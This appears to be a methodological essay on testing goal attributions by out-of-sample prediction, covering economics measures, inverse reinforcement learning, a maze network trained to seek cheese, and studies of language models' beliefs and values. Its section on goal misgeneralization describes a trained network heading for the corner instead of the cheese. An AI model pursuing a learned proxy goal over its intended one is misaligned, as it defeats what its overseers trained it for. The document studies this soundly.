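So an owner who searches these variables has a 47% chance of finding an irrelevant rule that fits perfectly. Once she has chosen a variable and a direction, an irrelevant rule has a (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of also predicting six new rooms. If she tests only one rule, about 0.7% of such searches will end with an irrelevant rule that passes the test. Lengthening the training log from six rooms to 12 also reduces the chance of finding a perfect but irrelevant rule from 47% to about 1%.

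The figure of 1 in 64 holds only if the six new rooms differ from one another and from the rooms in the original log. If they are two rooms that the robot entered three times each under the same conditions, the chance of passing rises to 1 in 4. If they are near-copies of the rooms in the original log, the rule is almost certain to pass, since she chose it because it fit those rooms. The same problem would arise in testing a chatbot with conversations that differ only in the user's name.

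It also depends on testing only one rule on the new rooms. If the owner tries another rule on the same six rooms each time one fails, the chance that at least one of 20 irrelevant rules passes is 1 − (63/64)²⁰, or about 27%. Selecting and testing a model on the same data is known as "double dipping" in neuroscience and "data snooping" in finance (Einsiedler, 2026, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*). An owner who wants to keep trying rules needs to test the final one on a second set of rooms, or at least count her attempts.

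Sometimes the right comparison is someone who always makes the same prediction, rather than a coin flip. If the robot tidies 80% of all rooms, someone who always predicts tidying will be right about six new rooms in a row 26% of the time. The held-out rooms need to include enough of both behaviours for this strategy to fail.

### Measuring what a model rules out

A good fit to the training contexts is more impressive if the model could have fitted little else. Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, studied a simple measure that allows for this by subtracting the proportion of possible outcomes that a theory would have fitted from the proportion of observations that it does fit. The proportion of possible outcomes is called the theory's area. For the customers choosing between steak, chicken and frog's legs, a theory's area is the proportion of the 24 possible choice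 functions that it fits. Suppose 100 customers each choose from every menu, with the hit rates below.

| Hypothesis | Hit rate | Area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Two rankings, divided by frog's legs | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Two rankings, divided by a dish picked afterwards | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Two rankings, divided freely | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The free division fits everybody and earns nothing. If the customers chose at random, every hypothesis would score about 0.

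Selten's measure counts only exact fits, which makes it unsuitable for many theories. Einsiedler points out that a theory whose predictions come from a formula with a few adjustable numbers usually covers a vanishingly small part of the possible outcomes, so its area is zero even if it can come very close to almost any outcome.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure closeness instead. They generate random sets of data that obey only some basic conditions, fit the model to each set, and divide the model's error by a naive rule's error. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 for a model that fits every set exactly and 1 for a model that never improves on the naive rule. They pair restrictiveness with completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that the model achieves on real data.

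They applied both measures to cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of choice under risk that predicts the sure sum people consider as good as a given lottery. The version they tested has three adjustable numbers, two for how people distort probabilities and one for how they value larger sums. On real answers about 25 lotteries, the theory was 95% complete. But it also achieved an average of 71% of the possible improvement on random answers, so its restrictiveness was only 0.29. Without the number for larger sums, it was still 91% complete, and its restrictiveness rose to 0.49. Another version with two adjustable numbers did worse on both measures (84% and 0.43), so counting adjustable numbers would not have distinguished these two versions.

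The same exercise works for the robot. If it had tossed a coin in each of the six rooms, always predicting its most common action would still have been right in about 3.9 rooms on average. The best single cut-off on battery level would have been right in about 4.5, and a separate goal for each room would have been right in all six. So an owner whose cut-off fits five of the six rooms has learned less about the robot than it may seem.

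Fudenberg and colleagues add that cross-validation doesn't make this check unnecessary, because it tends to favour more flexible models as the data grow. Einsiedler wants to go further, since even a held-out test scores a version of the theory that someone selected using similar data. She proposes drawing the adjustable numbers from what earlier studies found plausible and fitting nothing to the new sample. Under this test, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility theory, its older rival, kept 85%. A third theory, in which disappointing results weigh more heavily than others, kept 3%, so almost all of its success had come from fitting.

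Einsiedler also requires a theory's supporters to state in advance which domains the theory covers, and to include or exclude each domain as a whole. The cleaning firm would then have to decide whether the theory covers gyms before the robot had been in one.

### Measuring how well a model transfers

Einsiedler asks how much a theory predicts before anyone fits it to data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, test how well a fitted model predicts in a new domain. They fit a model to data from some domains, measure its error in another, and repeat this for every possible choice of domains. They then divide the error by the lowest error that any of the candidate models could have achieved if fitted directly to the new domain. A score of 1 means that the transferred model did as well as the best candidate fitted there.

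Their data were valuations of lotteries by 44 groups of people, from 14 papers. Flexible machine-learning algorithms usually did slightly better than the economists' models when fitted and tested within one group, but the economists' models did better when tested on new groups. There, the middle 90% of scores, where higher is worse, ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees. A random split of the data would therefore have favoured the algorithm that was more likely to go badly wrong in a new group.

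This is encouraging for people who want to use goals to predict behaviour, but the economic models had an advantage because the algorithms struggled with new lotteries, not with new people. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had seen the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. A goal model may similarly have little advantage over a goal-free predictor until the situations change. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) says that more empirical work is needed to establish how broadly the advantage of economic models holds.

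Andrews and colleagues also show how little a handful of domains can guarantee. If there are *n* domains and the model is fitted to *r* of them at a time, the largest error in the tests bounds the error in one further domain with a probability of at least

(*n* − *r*) / (*n* + 1)

With six buildings and a model fitted to one at a time, the guarantee is 5/7, or about 71%. Fitting the model to four buildings at a time should improve it but lowers the guarantee to 2/7. More visits to the same six buildings would improve the model without changing either figure. The guarantee also assumes that the new building comes from the same population as the others, which is doubtful if the firm chose buildings with friendly caretakers.

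The tester must also choose what counts as a domain. Andrews and colleagues note that treating each site in a set of experiments as a domain tests performance on new sites, some of them from papers already in the data, while treating each paper as a domain tests performance on new papers. The firm has the same choice between rooms and buildings, and should make it before seeing which gives the better score.

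### Inferring a reward and changing the environment

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have run a version of this test for years. They represent a goal as a reward, which assigns a number to each state of the environment or to each action in each state, and infer these numbers from an expert's behaviour. To test the result, they change the environment, train a new agent to maximise the inferred reward there, and measure how well it does by the expert's true reward, which they know because they chose it.

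Fitting the original behaviour proves very little here. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the expert took it. This reward is another form of the post hoc account of the robot. It explains the expert's behaviour perfectly but can give the wrong predictions in a changed environment.

Less obvious errors have the same effect. Let *r* be the true reward, *T*(*s*, *a*) the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and γ a discount on future rewards. For any function Φ of the state, the reward

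*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γΦ(*T*(*s*, *a*)) − Φ(*s*)

makes exactly the same behaviour optimal. The extra terms pay the agent for entering a state and charge it for leaving, so they cannot change which course is best. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a reward may fail elsewhere. It has the old *T* built into it, so a bonus for turning left may really be a bonus for reaching the place where left turns used to lead.

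Their remedy was to let the learned reward depend only on the state, with a separate term to absorb the extras. In the best-known test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the changed environment disabled two of its legs. According to Rawat and Rust, an agent trained to imitate the expert without isolating its reward failed completely, while one trained on the reward Fu and colleagues had inferred learned to crawl. *f-IRL* (2020) reports a similar crawl using a different method, but its authors could not match the performance Fu and colleagues had reported for theirs. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the tests to more complicated mazes and to an ant with legs twice as long.

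Behaviour in one environment is usually not enough to identify the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer to any other, while behaviour in one guarantees transfer only to small changes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to watch the expert. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst shortfall from the expert's performance, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the first set of training environments, every pair of environments differed to a similar degree. In the second, some pairs were much more alike than others.

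| Where the learner watched the expert | What it learned | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | behaviour only | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One environment | a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Several | behaviour only | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Several, in rotation | a reward | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Several, chosen to be informative | a reward | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Inferring a goal worked worse than copying the expert's actions when there was a single training environment, but better when there were several. Comparing only the rewards would not have shown this, which is a good reason to include a goal-free baseline.

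The informative environments were sometimes odd. In a separate maze experiment, the learner often chose to observe the expert in mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. Villin and colleagues also prove that if none of the training environments reveals some part of the reward, further demonstrations in them cannot remove the resulting error.

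These environments were small, with 20 states and five actions in the main experiments, and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer in a simulator of sepsis treatment. They needed a convention for choosing among the rewards that fit the same behaviour, and show how errors in the inferred reward carry over into the new environment. Estimating the reward and the new behaviour together removes part of this effect.

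In all these tests, the expert has the same reward everywhere. A system whose goal depends on context would be harder to test, because the observer would need enough variety within each set of contexts that share a goal. For example, observing a robot in homes and offices with different layouts might reveal its goal when its battery is high, but not when its battery is low.

### What a failed prediction means

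When a frozen model fails in a held-out context, the observer has Duhem's problem of deciding which assumption to blame. The robot may not have the goals in the model, it may switch between them by a different rule, or it may have the right goal for the context but pursue it badly.

The way the prediction fails can help identify the cause. If the rule gave "charger" but the robot tidied the room thoroughly, the index rule is the most likely cause. If the robot drove into a corner and stayed there, neither goal explains what it did. If it set off for the charger and got stuck on the doorstep, it probably wasn't competent enough to do what the model predicted. The firm can then change one thing at a time, for instance by removing the doorstep.

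The firm could excuse almost any failure by saying that the robot wanted the charger but couldn't get there. It should therefore state before the test what it expects the robot to be able to do, and check those abilities separately. Experiments that train a new agent on an inferred reward have a similar problem, because the agent may do badly even if the reward is right, simply because the training was poor.

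Mistaken beliefs are another possibility. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who do not always serve in the way most likely to win. The researchers could assume that servers want to win, so they could attribute the errors to wrong beliefs about where to serve. With a trained network, the goal is usually uncertain as well as the beliefs.

Even competence and accurate beliefs about the training environment may not be enough, as in Bellot and colleagues' example of the medical system. In their formula, an observer's ability to rule out a treatment depends partly on how common the new condition was in the old data. If nearly all the original patients had had the blood pressure that the second drug produces, the records would usually have been enough to rule out the worse treatment. A failure in a context very unlike the training ones is therefore weaker evidence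 against the proposed goals than a failure in a familiar one.

Once the firm has used the schools to work out what went wrong, the schools are part of the training data. The firm can revise the rule to fit them, but it will need another kind of building, perhaps a hospital, to test the revision.

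## A maze-solving network that sometimes seeks the cheese

In 2023 a small team tried to work out an index rule for a real trained network, and published enough of their work to show how they arrived at each part of the rule. The network came from an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took a game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, changed it so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner, and trained a network by rewarding it for reaching the cheese. When they then put the cheese somewhere else, the network ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained networks with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the network found cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it still showed some tendency to go to the corner until the region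 was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that other goals might explain the behaviour in their experiments. They tested this in another game, where a coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. An agent trained there might have learned to move right or to go to the wall, so they let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. For the maze, they showed only that the corner was a plausible goal.

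Mini and colleagues chose a network that had been trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and its input is a small picture of the whole maze. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

### Predictions on record

The team members wrote down predictions as they worked, to guard against hindsight. Shortly before the team published its results in March 2023, their supervisor, Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, invited readers to make forecasts too, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He asked what the network would do when the cheese was outside the usual region, and which features of a maze would affect whether it went to the cheese. He also asked how easily the team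 could redirect the mouse by editing the network's activations, the numbers it computes in turning the picture into a move. In an appendix, he listed ten distances, such as the number of steps from the cheese to the corner, and asked whether each would matter with the others held fixed.

Some questions were hard to score. For one, readers had to divide their confidence between a single objective, several contextually activated goals, and something weirder, but the question did not specify any behaviour that would settle the matter. One reader of TurnTrout gave 10%, 40% and 50%, while another gave 80%, 15% and 5%. On the related question of whether the team would conclude that the network combined a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one, a third reader answered "conclude what you want".

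The editing questions were more definite. Readers' estimates of the chance that nobody could easily steer the mouse to a range of places in most mazes ranged from 7% to 75%. The mouse turned out to be partly steerable. Mini and colleagues could often draw it to a chosen spot by changing one activation out of 32,768, but this worked less well for spots away from the upper right. Turner roughly estimated that changing about 11 activations worked 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. He had not recorded a prediction before trying the edit. He also told a reader that the team had not answered every question on the list, and had included some to avoid giving away what it had found.

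Turner did propose one behavioural experiment before the project began. He wanted to know whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choice after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that cares only about getting its reward soon should respond only to the number of steps, but shard theory suggested that a network might also respond to how close the cheese looks. The team found the effect in its first analysis.

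One commenter on TurnTrout's post asked whether the team had also written down what it would expect if its assumptions were false. Without this, the commenter pointed out, someone whose prediction fails can explain the failure away and keep their preferred assumptions. This is Duhem's problem again, and recording a forecast in advance does not solve it.

### From videos to three distances

Mini and colleagues drew the other candidate variables from videos of the network's runs, which gave them the impression that its choice depended on how close the cheese, the corner and the mouse's last fork in the route were to one another. They turned these impressions into measurements and found four that together correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3% of test mazes. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right in 69.1%. However, they had picked the four by checking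 which ones reduced accuracy on test mazes when dropped, so those mazes were not an independent test of the result. One of the four also had the opposite effect to the one they expected. A reader, Dan Braun, warned that when variables are correlated, even the direction of an effect can be misleading.

The team's reply came in April from Peli Grietzer (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, with help from Turner. He measured distance in two ways, in steps and in a straight line, between five pairs of places:

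- the cheese and the fork, which the team calls the decision square;
- the cheese and the top-right square;
- the cheese and the top-right 5×5 region;
- the decision square and the top-right square;
- the decision square and the top-right 5×5 region.

That makes ten variables, and the position of the cheese in the picture is the eleventh. Using every combination made it harder to pick convenient ones, but the idea that these places mattered still came from watching the network.

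Grietzer started with 10,000 runs, each in a different maze. The team left out the many mazes where the cheese lay on the way to the corner, since the mouse didn't have to choose between the two, and also those with the cheese in the training region. This left 5,239 runs. These exclusions depend only on the maze, so they satisfy the rule about independent contexts.

Grietzer predicted whether the mouse reached the cheese, but in some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues admit that they at first dismissed such mazes as "exceptions" because they expected to find only two goals. A rule that predicts when the mouse will not reach the cheese therefore does not yet predict when the network seeks the corner.

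The method was logistic regression, which uses the formula

Pr(mouse reaches the cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Here each *x* is a distance and each *b* is its coefficient. A negative coefficient means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as the corresponding distance grows. Grietzer fitted the coefficients to a random 80% of the runs, measured accuracy on the other 20%, and averaged the accuracy over many such splits.

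| Distances in the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Best single distance: cheese to 5×5 region, straight line | 77.5% |
| All six that beat 71.4% on their own | 84.1% |
| Three: cheese to corner in a straight line, decision square to cheese in steps and in a straight line | 82.4% |
| The three without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| The three without steps to cheese | 81.9% |
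| The three without straight line to cheese | 81.7% |

The three-distance rule makes nearly two-fifths fewer errors than always predicting "cheese". Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the network chooses its moves partly at random.

Grietzer cut the six distances to three because of the correlations that Braun had warned about. In these mazes, cheese that is a long walk from the decision square is usually far away in a straight line too, with a correlation of 0.886 between the two distances. When two variables are nearly the same, many pairs of coefficients give similar predictions. For instance, coefficients of −2.5 on one and +1.1 on the other give predictions similar to those from −1.4 on one alone. The variance inflation factor is a common measure of this problem, and values above 4 are taken as a warning. Two of the six distances had factors of about 108, while the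 highest among the final three was 4.66.

All six distances had negative coefficients when Grietzer used them one at a time, but some changed sign when he used them together. He kept the three whose signs stayed negative across 2,000 random splits. The table compares the six coefficients with the forecasts of one reader who had answered TurnTrout's appendix. The comparison is approximate because the reader was asked to hold all ten distances fixed, while the regression included only six.

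| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese the closer it is to… | Reader's forecast | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| the decision square, in a straight line | 70% | −0.523 |
| the decision square, in steps | 73% | −1.200 |
| the top-right square, in a straight line | 90% | −2.522 |
| the top-right square, in steps | 92% | +1.142 |
| the 5×5 region, in a straight line | 80% | +0.282 |
| the 5×5 region, in steps | 82% | −0.003 |

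The reader's most confident forecast had the wrong sign. Grietzer treats such reversals as artefacts that correspond to no intuitive mechanism, but this one has a simple explanation. The decision square is where the routes to the cheese and the corner part, and the maze has no loops, so the route from the cheese to the corner must pass through it:

steps(cheese to corner) = steps(decision square to cheese) + steps(decision square to corner)

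If the walk to the cheese stays the same length, a longer route from the cheese to the corner means a longer walk from the decision square to the corner. The positive coefficient therefore means the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner is farther away. A reader of the March post had suggested the same explanation for the sign that puzzled the team there.

Adding this one distance to the final three also raises accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, as high as with all six. Grietzer's way of choosing variables suited his purpose of finding influences he could interpret with some confidence. But someone who only wanted to predict the mouse's behavior would have kept the fourth distance.

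### New runs, edited mazes and other networks

Random splits were a weak test of the rule, because the same program generated the mazes on both sides of each split. Grietzer could instead have fitted the rule to small mazes and tested it on large ones. That might well have changed the result, since cheese ten squares from the corner is fairly near it in a 25×25 maze but at the other end of an 11×11 maze.

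The team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, though still in the same kind of maze. Most of the findings held up, including which distances predicted best and which changed sign. But dropping the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese no longer reduced accuracy. Turner had proposed looking for an effect of this distance before the project began. The distance from the cheese to the corner, which the team had picked out from videos, mattered much more, so Turner's hypothesis was not the more reliable of the two despite being proposed earlier.

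Grietzer reported the result and said he believed only weakly in the straight-line effect. According to a footnote, Turner would no longer have made it a headline finding. But in October, Mini and colleagues published a paper on the network and again said in the main text that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. They report that their conclusions held on another 10,000 mazes, but don't mention that one of the three distances had made no difference there. In an appendix, they are more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps.

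The same appendix applies the three distances to 13 networks, including the original, that Langosco and colleagues had trained with corner regions of different sizes. The coefficients for the distance from cheese to corner and the number of steps to the cheese are negative in all 13. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese is zero in three networks, positive in one, and most negative in the network that the team had been studying. These networks provide a more varied test than another batch of mazes would. However, because the team fitted new coefficients for each network, the comparison shows which distances matter in the others but not whether the original rule would predict their behavior.

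The team also edited mazes by hand. Moving a few walls can lengthen the walk from the decision square to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, and Grietzer says this reliably made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese. The team judged this by the mouse's first move from the decision square, because a longer walk also gives a mouse that moves partly at random more chances to take a wrong turn. These edits separate distances that are usually correlated, so they are better evidence of causation than the regression. But the team did not report how many edits it tried or how often they worked. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance to the cheese were harder to make and had mixed results.

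### Several goals or one

Mini and colleagues argue that the network has several goals that depend on context. If features of the maze predict whether the mouse gets the cheese, they reason, then the network is not choosing its goal at random. But a single goal could make the behaviour just as predictable. Suppose that reaching the cheese is worth *C* and reaching the corner is worth *K*, and that each step of delay multiplies the value by a discount γ, which is less than 1. From a decision square *a* steps from the cheese and *b* steps from the corner, the mouse should go for the cheese when *C*γ^*a* is greater than *K*γ^*b*, or equivalently when

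ln(*C*/*K*) + (*b* − *a*) ln(1/γ) > 0

Like a robot that charges only in order to keep tidying, this mouse has one goal and needs no index rule.

Grietzer rejects this model because straight-line distances play no role in it. The second batch of runs weakens his case about the distance to the cheese, but the distance from the cheese to the corner has a large effect that the model does not explain. He then suggests a better rival, in which the mouse gains more value each turn the closer it is to the corner, gets a fixed bonus for touching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. Such a mouse would give up little value by detouring to cheese near the corner, and more if the cheese were far from it. Grietzer doubts that this model would hold up under detailed testing but says it deserves "a fair shot". He did not fit it to the runs, so its accuracy cannot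 be compared with the 82.4% of his three distances.

He prefers to describe the network as a coalition of simpler habits whose influence depends on the situation. He thinks a single utility function might make the same predictions, but only by combining distances in a way that would sound gerrymandered. He also suspects that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would be evidence against a fixed utility function. The regression can't test this because it uses only one decision per maze. The team's maps of what the network would do from every square are more useful for this question.

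Evidence from inside the network more directly supports the idea that it handles the cheese and the corner separately. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (groups of activations) that seem to track the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Subtracting the difference that seeing the cheese makes to the activations made the mouse mostly ignore it. A different edit drew the mouse towards the corner, and the two edits also worked when combined.

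These results don't show that the network's goals change with context. A commenter on Mini and colleagues' March post asked why it described a channel as part of the motivation to seek cheese, when the channel might only record where the cheese is. Turner answered that a motivation must ultimately be made of such parts. Grietzer answered that different channels seemed to encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. But a mouse with a single discounted goal would also need to know where the cheese is, so moving the cheese in its representation would redirect that mouse too.

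A commenter on Grietzer's post thought that the whole pattern came from limited training. The commenter expected the network to become a nearly pure cheese-finder if it were trained with a more advanced learning algorithm called DreamerV3, or with cheese placed in a few more regions, and offered even odds that a DreamerV3 agent would reach the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that, and pointed out that a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region still sometimes went to the corner. They did not run the experiment.

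### Later maze agents

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of how to prevent this kind of failure, uses a new version of the environment called *Cheese in the Corner*. Its mazes are all the same size, with walls made by placing blocks at random. Mazes like these would be a harder test of the three-distance rule than more mazes from the original generator.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the closest later work on predicting how such agents behave. Brown and Young trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. They tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

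A preference model gives each object a score for each agent, and the probability of choosing object *A* over object *B* depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the rest. One ranking for each agent therefore explains most of its choices without an index rule. But the held-out pairs combined objects that the agent had already met in other pairs, so this split is also a mild test.

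Brown and Young's next test was harder. They predicted an agent's preferences from its training history, without using any of its choices. In their model, the value of an object is

*V* = φ · *Sw*

where φ lists the object's features, *w* holds ten numbers that change during simulated training, and *S* describes how readily the agents learn each feature and how much they confuse one with another. Training on a red cross raises the value of red crosses up to a fixed level, and raises the value of other objects according to their similarity to a red cross. A second stage of training starts from the values left by the first. The same 57 settings serve all 298 agents, and Brown and Young fit them to the behaviour of some agents in order to predict others.

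They held out agents for testing both at random and by kind of training. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of agents with two. Another, fitted to agents trained without distracting objects, predicted the preferences of agents trained with them. Both did better than the alternatives tested, including one that considered only the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, even though reversing the order could change an agent's preferences considerably.

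This is a much stricter ex ante test than the 2023 team gave its three distances, but it covers a narrower question. Brown and Young predict which of two objects an agent will prefer overall, averaging over mazes where the objects are near or far away. Their *S* also depends on the type of network. In their experiments, shape usually influenced preferences more than colour did, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to seek a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

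## Predicting language models in unseen framings, domains and deployments

Researchers can put the same decision to a language model in many wordings and settings, so they can hold out far more contexts than they could with a maze. Smolin and Wilder have made the fullest use of this so far. They asked whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief about an unknown fact, could predict 16 of the model's answers about that case.

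The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read part of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the unknown fact was one player's role. In the scientific domain, it read about an experiment that compared two groups of people, and the unknown fact was which group would have the higher average result.

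For every case, each of nine models gave a numerical probability, two multiple-choice estimates of the likelihood, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision came without further instructions, such as whether to recommend screening the patient. The other 12 combined four sets of payoffs with three framings. For kidney disease, one set looked like this:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
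- Missing a case of the disease costs nine times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- A bet gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

Someone who wants the best average result should start saying yes at the same probability in all three. If the first payoff is *r* times the second, that threshold is

τ = 1 / (*r* + 1)

which is 10% when *r* is 9. The other values of *r* gave thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%. Anyone can work out these thresholds from the prompts before a model has answered.

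### Keeping one number from encoding everything

The test would be vacuous without limits on how the number maps to answers. Its digits could serve as a list, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that 0.1011… stood for yes, no, yes, yes and so on through all 13 decisions. Smolin and Wilder prevent this by assuming that the probability of a yes follows the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(*z*), with β > 0

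where *z* is the belief and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case. A stronger belief therefore always makes a yes more likely.

Suppose that a model follows such rules without any randomness. As *z* rises from 0 to 1, each decision can change only once, from no to yes. Once α and β are fixed, the 13 decisions can form at most 14 of the 2¹³, or 8,192, possible patterns. A single battery cut-off restricted the robot's owner in the same way. The restriction reduced accuracy very little, since predictions were nearly identical when Smolin and Wilder allowed more flexible curves or gave each case two numbers.

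### New framings and new domains

Smolin and Wilder set aside 20% of the cases for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the model's three probability estimates and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Both scores were much lower for weaker models.

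In this test, the formula for each question had still been fitted to the model's answers to that question in other cases. The harder tests removed this help. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two framings and predicted the third, then fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and finally held out a framing and a domain together. They could no longer give each question its own settings, so they used the threshold in the prompt:

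logit Pr(yes) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

with the same α and β for every question. For the most capable models, the predictions in all three tests still put the cases in nearly perfect order and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. When Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* only from the probability estimates, they explained less of the variance in Werewolf after fitting to the other two domains.

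Weaker models lost much more accuracy in the harder tests, partly because their thresholds depended on the framing. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about costs. The strongest models' thresholds varied little with the framing and were close to the ones in the prompts. A single number can therefore describe a weak model's beliefs reasonably well within a familiar framing, but an observer needs to see how the model responds to each new framing before predicting its decisions there.

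A model's belief can also vary between runs on the same case. In a separate experiment, two models wrote five pieces of reasoning about each case and then gave five probability estimates after each piece. About half the variation in a case's estimates depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. A forecaster can use the reasoning to predict the decision that follows, but doesn't have it before the run begins.

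These results concern beliefs and do not establish that the models have goals. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt states the payoffs or the threshold, so a model can do well by estimating the facts consistently and following the instruction. The plain question about screening states neither, so the probability at which a model starts to recommend screening might show how it weighs a missed disease against a needless test. But the tests on new framings and domains used only the decisions with stated payoffs or thresholds. To test a goal model in the same way, researchers could supply the facts, infer how the language model weighs the outcomes, and predict its decisions in a domain they had not used for the inference.

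### Inferring what a model values

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use nearly this design. Three language models played games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment. In one game, the players could pay into a fund that benefited both. In another, they had to pay in enough to avoid the risk of a loss. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could run out. The partner followed a fixed rule that the prompt disclosed, so the model did not have to guess its moves.

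Abels and colleagues describe a model's preferences with the formula

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*

where *X* is the model's earnings, *Y* the partner's earnings and *E* the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* say how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment, and *a* says how much of its concern for money is for the partner's. The sizes of *m*, *q* and *e* must add up to 1.

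Abels and colleagues also allow for imperfect decisions. A model may discount the future, plan only one step ahead, repeat its last move, sometimes choose at random, or choose imprecisely between moves of similar value. A low contribution to the fund could mean that the model cares little about its partner or that it failed to look ahead. Abels and colleagues represent these imperfections with only five numbers, which they estimate along with the preferences. This gives them less room to explain away a failed prediction than the cleaning firm has, since the firm could blame almost any failure on the robot's incompetence.

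They randomly generated 500 scenarios for each game and tested whether a model of preferences fitted to one game could predict play in the others. They also inferred preferences from 15 simpler tasks, such as dividing money or choosing whether to pay for the retirement of emission permits. These preferences did not consistently predict play in the games, whereas the models fitted to one game predicted play in the others to some extent. This tests prediction in kinds of context that were not used for fitting. However, in most conditions the prompt gave the language model a persona with particular priorities, such as caring equally about its own earnings and its partner's. Success in those conditions may show only that the language model follows the same instruction in several games, not that it has stable values of its own.

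### Rankings fitted to choices

The best-known evidence that language models do have values of their own comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

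Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

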